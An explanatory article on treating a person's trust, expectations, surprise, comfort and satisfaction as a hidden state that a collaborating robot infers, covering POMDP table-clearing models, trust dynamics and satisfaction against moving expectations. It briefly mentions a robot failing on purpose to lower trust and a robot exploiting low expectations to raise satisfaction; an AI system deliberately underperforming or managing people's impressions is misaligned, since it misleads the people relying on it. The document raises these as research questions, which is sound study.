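# Human satisfaction as a hidden state that a collaborating robot must infer

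## The problem and the model used to state it

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot work together in a shared space on tasks such as clearing a table, cooking or assembling parts. The robot can see where the objects are and how far the work has got, but it cannot see the person's trust, expectations, surprise, comfort or satisfaction. These largely determine whether the person relies on the robot, steps in, or stops using it. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, point out that no sensor measures mental states directly, so a robot has to infer them from other data.

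A latent (or hidden) variable affects what happens, but nobody measures it directly. The latent variable here is the human internal state, meaning the person's trust, expectations, surprise, comfort and satisfaction at a given moment. Assistive machines have used models of mental state for some time. Lauri and colleagues describe one system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. It tracks the washing, displays a message when the person needs one, and can call a caregiver. Its model has hidden variables for the person's mental state and the stage of the washing.

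### The table-clearing task

A simpler case, and one that is easier to take apart, comes from Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot arm and a person clear five objects off a table: three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot starts moving towards one of the remaining objects. The person sees which one, and then either stays put and lets the robot carry on, or intervenes and puts the object on the tray by hand. This goes on until the table is empty. The team scores points for each object:

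| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays put, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person stays put, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success by the robot always scores higher than an intervention, on the assumption that it saves the person effort. Dropping a sealed bottle loses no points because the person can pick it up again, but dropping the can or the glass does, because the can spills and the glass breaks. For someone who cares only about the score, letting the robot try makes sense whenever its expected score is above 0, the score for stepping in. With the bottle, any chance of success is enough. With the can, the robot has to succeed more than two times in three, and with the glass more than three times in four.

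Chen and colleagues saw inexperienced participants stop the robot on its way to the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break, although the robot could handle everything on the table. Each time, the team lost 3 of the 8 points it could have earned. The robot could not have predicted this from the arrangement of the objects, because the same arrangement can call for a different first move depending on whether the person trusts the robot.

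### What a POMDP is

The team modelled the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model of acting step by step when part of the situation is out of sight. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set the model out for artificial intelligence researchers, taking it over from operations research. Its parts, with their counterparts at the table, are these:

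- The states are all the situations that can arise. Each object is either on the table or gone, which makes 32 arrangements. The person's trust is at one of seven levels, so there are 224 states in all.
- The actions are the robot's options, here the objects it can still reach for.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. After the robot lifts a bottle, the bottle is gone and the person's trust has probably risen.
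- The observations are what the robot can register after an action: the new arrangement, and whether the person stepped in.
- The observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. A person with little trust is more likely to step in at the glass.
- The reward is the score in the table above.
- The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

Chen and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward by one per cent. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a one per cent chance, at each step, that the work ends there. The discount is so small that the order of the objects hardly matters in itself. If the person never intervenes, the robot collects 7.89 points by taking the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, and 7.79 points by working in the reverse order. A single intervention at the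 glass lowers the total by about 3 points, so the best order depends almost entirely on what the person will do.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. This is a strong assumption for a model that includes a person, because people remember earlier events. Chen and colleagues accept that someone's choice may depend on the whole history of the interaction, which grows longer with every step, but they use trust to stand in for that history. In their model, two people with the same level of trust are equally likely to step in at the same moment, whether they reached that level by watching three successes or started with it. This is an approximation, but the planning problem would be extremely hard without one like it.

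### Why a hidden state calls for a belief

Since the robot cannot observe the person's trust directly, it works from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given everything it has observed so far. At the table, the belief about trust is seven probabilities that add up to 1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each combination of belief and arrangement of objects.

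A good decision depends on how unsure the robot is, so Kaelbling and colleagues found that the simpler approach of storing only the most probable state and acting as if it were true is insufficient in general. The Tiger problem, a toy example that Lauri and colleagues use throughout their survey, illustrates this. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Finding the treasure earns 10 and finding the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen, which reduces the reward by 1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one listen, the agent's best guess is 85 per cent likely to be right, but opening a door based on that guess is worth −6.5 on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). If a second listen agrees with the first, the best guess stays the same, but its probability of being right rises to about 97 per cent and opening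 the door is worth about +6.7 on average.

The robot at the table faces a milder version of this situation. If it misjudges the person's trust and reaches for the glass, the person takes the glass away and the robot can't try again.

After each step, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule. If it has computed the belief correctly, it no longer needs the record of past actions and observations, because that record would not improve the estimate. The framework does not treat actions that gather information as a separate category. When the robot reaches for the fish can, it moves the can and also observes whether this particular person steps in when there is something to lose. The robot gains evidence even if the person does nothing.

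### The task state and the person's state

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) generalize this arrangement in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*. The state at each moment is a pair, (e, p). The task state, e, consists of the positions of things in the workspace and the progress of the work, which the robot can observe. The human internal state, p, includes, for example, trust, expectations about the robot's competence, surprise, comfort and overall satisfaction. The table-clearing model fits this form, with p reduced to one number for trust. The robot receives only cues about p, such as a remark, a facial expression, a change of posture, or the person's passivity in a shared task.

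The robot can observe e directly, so it needs a belief only about p. At the table, it tracks 7 probabilities instead of 224. A model that separates visible from hidden variables in this way is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) uses one for factory work because the visible variables there far outnumber the hidden ones.

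Tsoi and colleagues also split the transition model in two. With a for the robot's action, o for what it observes, and a prime for the next moment, the parts are

P(e′ | e, a) for the task, and P(p′ | p, a, e, o) for the person.

The first is ordinary physics and task logic. The second describes how the person's internal state changes in response to the robot's actions and their outcomes. They need separate treatment because one event can have a large effect in one part and almost none in the other. When the robot drops a sealed bottle, the score does not change and the person can pick the bottle up, but the person's trust falls, and the team may lose the glass two steps later as a result.

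Waiting is the clearest case of an action that may affect the person without changing the task. Tsoi and colleagues count it among the robot's actions because someone watching a robot stand still may lose trust in it. The table-clearing robot could not wait and had to reach for an object at every step.

The split does not quite fit the table-clearing task. In the formula for the task, e′ depends on e and the robot's action, but not on the person's action. At the table, whether the robot ends up holding the wine glass also depends on whether the person steps in, and so indirectly on trust. Chen and colleagues explicitly include the human action in their transition function. Anyone applying the general formulation to a task where the person also handles the objects would have to do the same.

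*Coadaptive Value Alignment*, published in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems, proposes a reward with one part for the task and one for the person's satisfaction. Its authors have not built a robot that estimates p and plans with it. Their only evidence from people is a preliminary study in which students took turns driving a four-legged Spot robot to a goal and watching others drive it. The drivers were told to steer either competently or incompetently, and the observers did not know which. The observers' ratings of competence followed the instruction fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.69). The drivers' own ratings followed it more closely (0.78), but they knew what they had been told to do. The study supports the premise that people form an impression of a robot's competence from the way it moves. Because a person was steering, the study could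 not test whether a robot can estimate that impression or use it well.

### Hidden states that change and unknowns that stay fixed

Some hidden facts about a person do not change during the work. In one task that Nikolaidis and colleagues studied, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. From demonstrations by 18 people, the researchers' algorithm found two types of worker. The "safe" type wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and the "efficient" type wanted it to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. The participants' answers to a later questionnaire supported this grouping. The robot had to infer a new worker's type, which it treated as constant.

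A hidden quantity is much easier to deal with if it stays constant. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) proved that such a problem is equivalent to a set of fully visible problems, one for each value the hidden quantity might have. The robot only has to find out which of these problems it is in, and old evidence stays valid. The Tiger problem is like this if the game ends when the agent opens a door. In the original version, the game then starts again with the tiger behind a random door, and everything the agent has heard becomes useless.

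Much research on human-robot collaboration assumes that what the robot must infer about the person stays fixed. One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which the person and the robot both try to maximise the person's reward. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes the robot in this framework as able to see everything except that reward. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, observe that most work on inferring people's goals also assumes the goal is constant, and they built a kitchen robot that allows it to change. In a demonstration, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie and switched halfway through to a fruit parfait, which shares many of the same early steps. The robot detected the switch when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, and then fetched oatmeal. An older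 method, which allows for changes of goal but considers only a short stretch of recent actions, did not recognise the new goal until the final step.

The robot had no part in the cook's change of mind, but its conduct does affect a person's trust, and it should plan for that. Suppose that a person would stop the robot from taking the wine glass now. If the reason is a settled preference for carrying the glass by hand, the order of work makes no difference. The robot can earn at most 5 points, from the bottles and the can, and it may as well start with the can. If the reason is low trust, taking the bottles is worth more than the one point each earns, because the person will probably allow it and each success makes an intervention at the glass less likely. The robot should then start with the bottles and leave the glass until last, when it could earn all 8 points. Chen and colleagues found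 that a robot that modeled trust in this way did take the bottles first, and that people intervened less often.

Whether an unknown is treated as fixed is partly the modeller's choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats even a person's preferences as a hidden state that changes through interaction with a system. A single model can also contain both fixed and changing unknowns. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), which concerns software assistants, describes a user with a fixed specification of the finished job and a changing "intent state" that records how much of that specification the user has revealed or refined.

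How fast a hidden variable changes also matters. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied drivers who repeatedly meet the same self-driving car as it tries to merge into their lane. Their model has one hidden variable for the driver's current tactics, such as pressing on or giving way, and a slower one for the driver's impression of the car as assertive or timid. The impression barely changes within a single merge, so a planner could treat it as fixed with little loss. Over many merges, though, drivers learn that a timid car will back down, and they stop letting it in.

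## What the hidden state contains: trust, expectation, surprise, comfort and satisfaction

The table-clearing model reduces the person's internal state to a single number for trust. Tsoi and colleagues add four more components but do not define them. The definitions come from several fields, including automation research, social psychology and consumer research. Clear definitions matter because an event can change one component without changing the others, and each component calls for a different response from the robot.

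### Trust

Researchers have used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, a willingness to accept risk, and the act of relying on someone. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found little agreement on a definition, though many studies of robots use the one from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Because trust is an attitude, other factors can affect whether a person acts on it. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because there is no time to switch the machine on. Because the definition includes vulnerability, trust matters only when the person depends on the robot and has something to lose. A person who lets a robot arm take a sealed bottle reveals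 little about their trust, since dropping the bottle would do no harm.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust tends to be steadier when it rests on several of these grounds rather than one. Chen and colleagues concentrated on performance. They assumed that trust depends mainly on how capable the robot seems, because the person and the robot share a score and nobody expects the robot to deceive.

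That is reasonable for clearing a table, but trust can also change because of the robot's purpose alone. Suppose a warehouse worker has packed boxes with a robot for a month and then learns that the company set it to keep its own pace even if the worker has to rush. The worker's estimate of the robot's skill stays the same. The robot has done nothing unexpected and has come no closer, and the boxes still leave on time. But the worker now has less reason to think the robot will help with the worker's own goals.

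Trust in a robot can also vary even when task results are similar. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a talking robot. One version offered encouragement and help when the person seemed stuck, while the other mostly just answered questions. Among the 24 people in the main analysis, trust averaged 67 on a 100-point scale with the first version and 39 with the second, but puzzle accuracy hardly differed (66 against 60 per cent). The result of this small pilot is fragile. When the researchers added back five sessions in which speech recognition had largely failed, the estimated effect fell by about half and its plausible range included zero. The encouraging robot also gave more useful guidance, so its manner may not fully explain the higher trust.

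Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it follows how well a particular function works or how able the machine is at a particular moment. A single number can describe the trust of someone who trusts a robot arm equally with everything, but not of someone who trusts it with bottles and doubts it with glass.

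Some people trust more readily than others. This disposition is nearly constant but unknown to the robot, while trust in a particular robot changes with experience. Lee and See conclude that disposition matters most at the start, when the person has little else to go on. A disposition to trust is different from overtrust. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a measure of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7 per cent.

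### Expected competence and surprise

Expected competence is the person's estimate of what the robot can do. The estimate can be wrong, so *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from the robot's true capability. In Lee and See's account, beliefs of this kind underlie trust but are distinct from it. Suppose someone building a chair with a robot assumes it can lift twenty kilograms, then reads in the manual that its limit is five. Their estimate of its strength drops, but every part of the chair is light, so they have no reason to trust the robot less with this job.

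In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) treat surprising behaviour as behaviour that violates expectations. They add that people who cannot anticipate how a robot will move are likely to have trouble coordinating their own movements with it, so surprise can matter even when the robot is doing well.

People can also be surprised by how good or how bad a robot is, so *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) leaves surprise out of its model.

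A model that tracks what a person expects may not need to store surprise, because it can work out the surprise from the next event. Suppose a robot has always cleared the table from left to right and one day starts on the right, working as well as ever and keeping the same distance from the person. The person looks up, surprised, and then carries on. If the robot does the same thing the next day, the person will be less surprised, because their expectation has shifted.

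### Comfort

Comfort is how at ease a person feels around the robot. Much of it is perceived safety, which may differ from actual safety. Suppose a robot always hands over the right tool on time but swings its arm close to the person's face. After ten handovers, the person expects the movement and trusts that the tool will arrive, but still leans back every time. However, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues list proximity among the things that affect trust, so a robot that keeps crowding someone may eventually lose their trust as well.

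Researchers have defined comfort less carefully than trust. A common measure is the discomfort part of the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, or RoSAS. *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), the scale's entry in the HRI Scale Database, notes that the scale's developers define competence and warmth but never explicitly define discomfort. In practice, six words define it: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive. Some of these words concern threat and others only oddness, so a person who finds the robot clumsy but harmless could get the same score as a person who is somewhat afraid of it.

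In *Evaluating Social Perception of Human-to-Robot Handovers*, Pan, Croft and Niemeyer used RoSAS to study people handing objects to a robot. They varied the arm's starting position, how it grasped the object and how fast it drew back. The grasp and the speed affected how competent and discomforting the robot seemed. People also found it less discomforting as the handovers went on, so comfort may depend on familiarity as well as on how the robot moves.

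### Satisfaction

Satisfaction is the person's overall evaluation of working with the robot, and it depends on both the results and what the person expected. The standard account in consumer research is Richard Oliver's 1980 expectation-disconfirmation theory. A buyer compares how the product performs with what they expected, and their satisfaction rises or falls depending on whether it did better or worse. The expectation also affects satisfaction directly, because it sets the baseline from which the comparison raises or lowers it.

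Tsoi and colleagues take a similar idea from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. For a person working with a robot, the reference point is the performance they expect. Suppose a team scores 6 of the 8 points at the table. Someone who expected 4 has gained 2, and someone who expected 8 has lost 2. The second person's disappointment will probably be stronger than the first person's pleasure.

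The two theories differ on the value of low expectations. If only the distance from the reference point counts, a lower expectation makes any given result look better. In Oliver's theory, a lower expectation also lowers the starting level, which offsets some of that benefit.

A person's satisfaction may also depend on the robot's past performance. Tsoi and colleagues point out that people often prefer performance that improves to performance that declines, even when the total output is the same. A robot that fails twice and then succeeds three times may leave a better impression than one that succeeds three times and then fails twice. All of this is borrowed from psychology, and Tsoi and colleagues did not measure anyone's satisfaction with a robot.

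Satisfaction can fall while the other components stay about the same. Suppose a person has watched the arm lift hundreds of wine glasses and knows it succeeds four times in five, which makes it sensible to let it try. This time it drops the glass. The person expected occasional drops, so they are not very surprised and have little reason to change their estimate of the arm's ability or their trust in it. But they are less satisfied, because the glass is broken and the team has lost 9 points.

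### How researchers ask about these states

The most direct way to learn about someone's internal state is to ask. Researchers also use the answers as the correct values when they train a model to estimate the state from cues. Three common questionnaires cover different ground:

| Questionnaire | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Muir's trust questions | How well they can predict the robot from moment to moment; how far they can count on it to do its job; how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations later; how much they trust it overall |
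| RoSAS | How well 18 words fit: six for competence (such as "capable" and "reliable"), six for warmth (such as "social" and "compassionate") and six for discomfort |
| NASA-TLX | The mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of the task; their own performance, effort and frustration |

Chen and colleagues measured trust with four questions from Bonnie Muir, who studied operators' trust in automated machinery. Participants in an online version of the table-clearing task answered them on a seven-point scale before the task began and again after each object, and the researchers averaged the four answers into one trust score. This average can be the same for people who trust the robot in different ways. Someone who answers 5 to every question scores 5, and so does someone who answers 7, 7, 1 and 5, who relies on the robot in this task but has almost no faith in it for later situations.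 The first question, about predictability, is also an odd fit, because a robot that drops every glass would rate highly on it.

The original RoSAS prompt concerns "the category robots", not any particular robot, so a researcher who wants an opinion of one robot on one job has to reword it. According to the HRI Scale Database, the final items also do not capture what the scale's developers had defined.

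NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, measures the load on the person instead of their opinion of the robot, and the two don't always change together. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), people walked past a robot that used one of several ways of moving. They rated it as more competent when it signalled the side on which it would pass and adapted to them than when it gave no such signal. But the way it moved had no significant effect on their ratings of effort, time pressure or their own performance. Workload also influences whether people rely on a machine, as Lee and See note, so a busy person's decision to leave a job to the robot is weaker evidence of trust.

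The timing of the questions matters as much as their wording. People usually fill in a questionnaire after the task, which yields one rating for the whole session. If a person's trust is 5 at the end, it may have been 5 throughout, or it may have dropped to 2 when the robot spilled the fish and risen again later. The final rating cannot show whether there was a drop, how deep it went or which action caused it. A transition model has to predict these changes, so final ratings alone are a poor basis for learning one. Heron and Lau acknowledge that their trust scales, completed after the session, may miss changes from moment to moment. One item concerned the percentage of the time that the robot was reliable, so people had to work out an average from memory.

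Asking people questions during the task reveals more, but each question interrupts the work and may alter the state that the researcher wants to measure. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using virtual reality, where they froze the scene shortly before and after each change in the robot's behaviour, collected ratings and then resumed. Researchers could not freeze a real arm and glass in this way without the person noticing. However, earlier research suggests that people may find virtual robots more discomforting than real ones.

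### One number or several

The practical case for using one number is strong. If the robot tracked the five components separately, with seven levels each, its belief would consist of 7⁵ = 16,807 probabilities instead of 7. Combined with the 32 arrangements of objects on the table, the model would have 537,824 states instead of 224. A model of that size also needs far more data, and every data point takes some of a person's time.

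There is also some evidence that a single number may be enough to describe the hidden state. People in the virtual-reality study rated how competent a robot guide was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were. Zhang and colleagues found that every pair of ratings had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6. In their factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind a set of ratings, a single factor explained 77 per cent of the variance.

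That result depends partly on what the robot did. It led people efficiently to their destination, spun on the spot or went the wrong way. A robot that spins on the spot looks incompetent, surprising and confusing, so the three ratings were unlikely to diverge. Nobody rated comfort or satisfaction, and the planned routes generally kept the robot out of people's personal space. The study shows that one number can summarise three impressions of a robot that is either working or obviously failing, but gives no reason to expect the same of a competent robot that comes too close. Using the same data, Diehl and colleagues predicted competence and clear intent separately, then used the competence prediction to search for the smallest change in the robot's movement that would make it look more capable.

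Xie and colleagues tested more directly whether people form several distinct impressions of a robot. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone. Half believed that another player was directing it, and the main results come from the other 200, who believed they were working with a robot. In the first task, the drone searched for targets at one of two places, which differed in weather and in the number of targets. Two of the drone's four versions were highly capable, succeeding every time in clear weather, 83 per cent of the time in rain and 66 per cent in thunderstorms. The other two succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Within each pair, one drone took risks to reach more targets and the other played safe. Xie and colleagues call this willingness to take risks the drone's "intention", which is different from the clarity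 of intent that Zhang and colleagues measured.

In each round, participants said where they would send the drone and guessed where it would go. They then either let it decide or gave up points to take control. After seeing the outcome, they rated its ability, its appetite for risk and their overall trust. After five rounds of searching, they played three rounds of mapping and three of fire-fighting, without seeing any outcomes. Mapping required the same skill as searching but offered no choice between more and less risk. Fire-fighting required a new skill but involved the same kind of gamble.

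The participants could tell the two traits apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the ability of the capable drones at 0.52 and of the others at 0.29, and the appetite for risk of the bold drones at 0.66 and of the cautious ones at 0.42. The two impressions also carried over differently to new tasks. Ratings of ability changed less between searching and mapping (by 0.14) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17), while ratings of appetite for risk changed more for mapping (0.22) than for fire-fighting (0.16). Both differences were small but statistically significant, and in the direction the researchers had predicted.

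Both impressions were related to overall trust, but trust alone was a poor guide to whether people would leave the decision to the drone. Xie and colleagues compared models using AIC, a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. The model with trust alone scored 82 points worse than the full model, a large difference. Some of that gap may be due to participants' own preferences, which the trust-only model left out. Removing intention from the full model worsened its score by 84 points, and removing ability worsened it by 39.

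Intention mattered so much because an appetite for risk is neither good nor bad in itself. People who preferred the riskier option tended to hand over to a drone they thought was bold, and cautious people tended not to. A single score from bad to good cannot represent this. But the players risked only points and never stood near a machine, so the study provides no evidence about comfort.

A robot that tracks only a single score also can't tell which remedy a person needs. Suppose three people would each rate their work with the robot arm at 3 out of 7. The first doubts that the arm can hold a glass, so it should clear the bottles first and let them watch it succeed. The second is sure that the arm can hold a glass but dislikes how close it swings. Clearing the bottles first wouldn't help this person, because every bottle means another swing past their face, so the arm should slow down or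 take a wider path. The third can't tell which object the arm is heading for, so it should make its target obvious sooner.

Not every robot needs all five components. A component is worth including if it affects what the person will do or what the robot should achieve, and if the robot can distinguish it from the others and act on it. The table-clearing arm could choose which object to take next and, in one version of the model, could fail on purpose to lower excessive trust. It did not choose how close to come to the person, and its only evidence of the person's state was whether they stepped in. A separate comfort variable would have raised the number of hidden combinations from 7 to 49, and the arm could have done very little with it.

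### Satisfaction as a summary

Tsoi and colleagues include several elements in the internal state but use satisfaction as a proxy for the relationships among them. They argue that nobody can fully write down what a person wants, and that a fixed reward cannot capture evaluations that change with history, context and expectations. Using satisfaction also makes planning easier, because the robot has to weigh only one quantity against progress on the task.

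"Satisfaction" can stand for quite different things. Tsoi and colleagues let the satisfaction part of the reward favour high trust, accurate expectations or pleasant surprises, depending on the domain. These goals can conflict. For example, a robot that hides its strengths will produce more pleasant surprises but less accurate expectations.

High satisfaction can also hide overtrust. Someone who wrongly believes that the arm never drops anything may be entirely happy with it until it drops a glass. A robot that tracked trust separately from satisfaction could compare that trust with its own success rate and detect the overtrust before a failure.

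Satisfaction is also difficult to measure. Tsoi and colleagues name three questionnaires as sources of correct values for the internal state: NASA-TLX, RoSAS and a scale of the robot's perceived social intelligence. None of them measures how satisfied the person is with the collaboration, so anyone training a robot to estimate satisfaction would first have to choose or write a questionnaire that does.

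## How the person's state changes with what the robot does

In the transition model for the person, P(p′ | p, a, e, o), the next internal state depends on what the robot does and on the person's previous state. Tsoi and colleagues present a study with the four-legged Spot robot as preliminary support for this model. Instructed competence correlated with perceived competence at 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for drivers. But the analysis matched each drive with the rating of that drive and left out what the person had thought beforehand, so it provides evidence only about the effect of the robot's behaviour. Someone who judged every drive afresh could produce the same correlations. The students also took turns, so many of the roughly 375 ratings presumably came from the same people, and the correlations are less certain than they would be with that many independent ratings.

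To test a model of how a person's state changes, researchers need several ratings from the same person, with known events in between. They have collected such data for trust, but hardly any for satisfaction.

### Trust that moves along a line

For the table-clearing task, Chen and colleagues assumed that a person's trust after each object depends only on their trust before it and on the outcome:

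T′ ~ N(αT + β, σ)

Here T is trust on the scale from 1 to 7, and N is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation given in brackets. There are nine outcomes, because with each of the three kinds of object the robot may succeed or fail, or the person may step in. Each outcome has its own α, β and σ. The standard deviation σ accounts for people with the same trust reacting differently to the same event.

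The expected change in trust is (α − 1)T + β, so when α is below 1 the change depends on where the person starts. Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 after a success, and that both are 0.6 after a failure. These numbers are made up to show how the model works:

| Trust before | Expected trust after a success | Expected trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

A success does the most for a doubtful person, and a failure costs the most with a trusting one.

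Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted the model to data from 222 people who did the task online, watching videos of the arm and rating their trust after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other. They treated each rating as true trust plus random error. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with steeper drops when trust was high. When people stepped in, their trust stayed flat or dropped slightly, which makes sense because someone who takes the glass away never finds out whether the robot would have managed it.

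The model is easy to fit and to plan with. But it represents a person's whole history with the robot only by their current level of trust, so a failure has the same expected effect on a newcomer as on someone with the same trust and a year's experience.

### Trust that accumulates evidence

Experience does seem to matter. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around the earlier finding that trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same machine. Their model keeps two running totals, s for successes and f for failures. A success adds a weight w_s to s, and a failure adds a weight w_f to f. The totals define a Beta distribution, which is a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the predicted trust is its mean:

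T = s / (s + f)

The starting totals represent the person's attitude before the work begins. As the totals grow, each new event changes the ratio less. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that both totals start at 10, a success adds 2 and a failure adds 5. A failure on the first task lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.40. After ten successes, a failure lowers it from 0.75 to 0.67, and after fifty, from 0.92 to 0.88.

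A failure after a long run of successes lowers trust the most in Chen and colleagues' linear model and the least in the Beta model. The two results may not conflict, because the people at the table saw at most five objects, which is too few for trust to settle. The linear model may work better for a robot that meets a new person every hour, and the Beta model for one that works with the same person for weeks.

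Guo and Yang also worked out where trust ends up. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

and the starting totals no longer matter. When failures weigh more than successes, this limit lies below r. With weights of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, trust in a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten settles at 0.78, and trust in one that succeeds seven times out of ten settles at 0.48. If trust and reliability are on the same scale, such a person never becomes calibrated, however long they watch.

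The test data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, helped them. They reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang learned typical parameter values from the other 38, adjusted them to the person's ratings in the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and predicted the remaining ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek. Optimo normally also uses the person's interventions, but Guo and Yang removed that part to make the three models comparable.

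The average hides large differences between people. Most participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but Guo and Yang also found "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down throughout, and four "disbelievers", who reported almost no trust from beginning to end. A robot can't win over a disbeliever by doing its job well, so it would misjudge such a person if its model used performance alone.

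The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes. If a software update fixed a clumsy robot, its old failures would still count against it as much as new ones. And because the totals change only at the end of a task, the model counts a delivery in which the robot nearly hit the person as just as much of a success as a smooth one.

### Updating trust during a task

Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* with a version that updates trust at every step of a movement. Their robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle to a target in 20 steps. A person first demonstrated the task by guiding the arm by hand, and a neural network learned from these demonstrations to score each step between −1 and 1. A step counts as a success if it scores above a threshold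 and as a failure otherwise. An ageing factor is meant to give old evidence less weight.

A failure adds much more to its total than a success with a score of the same size adds to its own, even though the fitted weights differ only mildly (4.54 for failures and 3.79 for successes). A success adds its weight multiplied by the score, while a failure adds its weight multiplied by e raised to the absolute value of the score. A successful step with a score of 0.5 therefore adds about 1.9 to one total, and a failed step with a score of −0.5 adds about 7.5 to the other.

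In five test runs, the new version's estimates differed from the reported trust by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 for Guo and Yang's model. The new version was slightly less accurate on the two runs in which the robot succeeded and much more accurate on the other three. But all the runs involved one participant, a 25-year-old man with experience of working with robots, and he reported his trust only at the end of each run. In one run the estimate fell from 16 per cent to below 10 and then rose to 21. The method is supposed to capture this kind of change, but without a report from partway through the run, there is no way to check whether his trust dipped too.

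### Satisfaction against a moving expectation

A model of satisfaction must track what the person expects as well as the latest result. Tsoi and colleagues name two components, a reference point and losses that weigh more than gains, but they give no equation for how satisfaction changes. In a simple model with both components, satisfaction changes after each result by the difference between the result and the expectation, and a shortfall counts double. The expectation then moves halfway towards the result.

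Suppose a person starts with an expectation of 0.6 and the robot's performance over three tasks is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Another person starts with the same expectation but sees the same results in reverse order. All the parameters are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from people working with a robot.

| Task | Rising: expected, got | Change in satisfaction | Falling: expected, got | Change in satisfaction |
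|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.60, 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.70, 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.65, 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Total | | −0.05 | | −0.50 |

The average performance is 0.6 in both cases, which is what both people expected at the start. The person who sees performance rise ends up almost neutral, while the person who sees it fall ends up with a clear loss.

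The two totals differ because the expectation moves. If the expectation stayed at 0.6, both orders would total −0.2. If it moved but shortfalls counted only once, the totals would be +0.15 and −0.15. Doubling the shortfalls lowers both totals and widens the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.45.

The advantage of improving does not last, because the person who saw the robot improve now expects 0.675 and the other person expects 0.525. If the robot scores 0.6 on the fourth task, the first person loses another 0.15 and the second gains 0.075. A planner that looked only three tasks ahead would miss this cost. (A robot might also exploit the low expectation, which is a problem for any design that makes satisfaction the goal.)

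### The order of events

The trust models also treat order differently. If a robot succeeds three times and fails twice, the Beta model uses only the totals, so with the made-up weights above, trust ends at 0.44 in any order. In the model that places trust on a line, with the made-up coefficients and a starting trust of 4, trust ends at about 4.6 if the failures come first and 2.9 if they come last.

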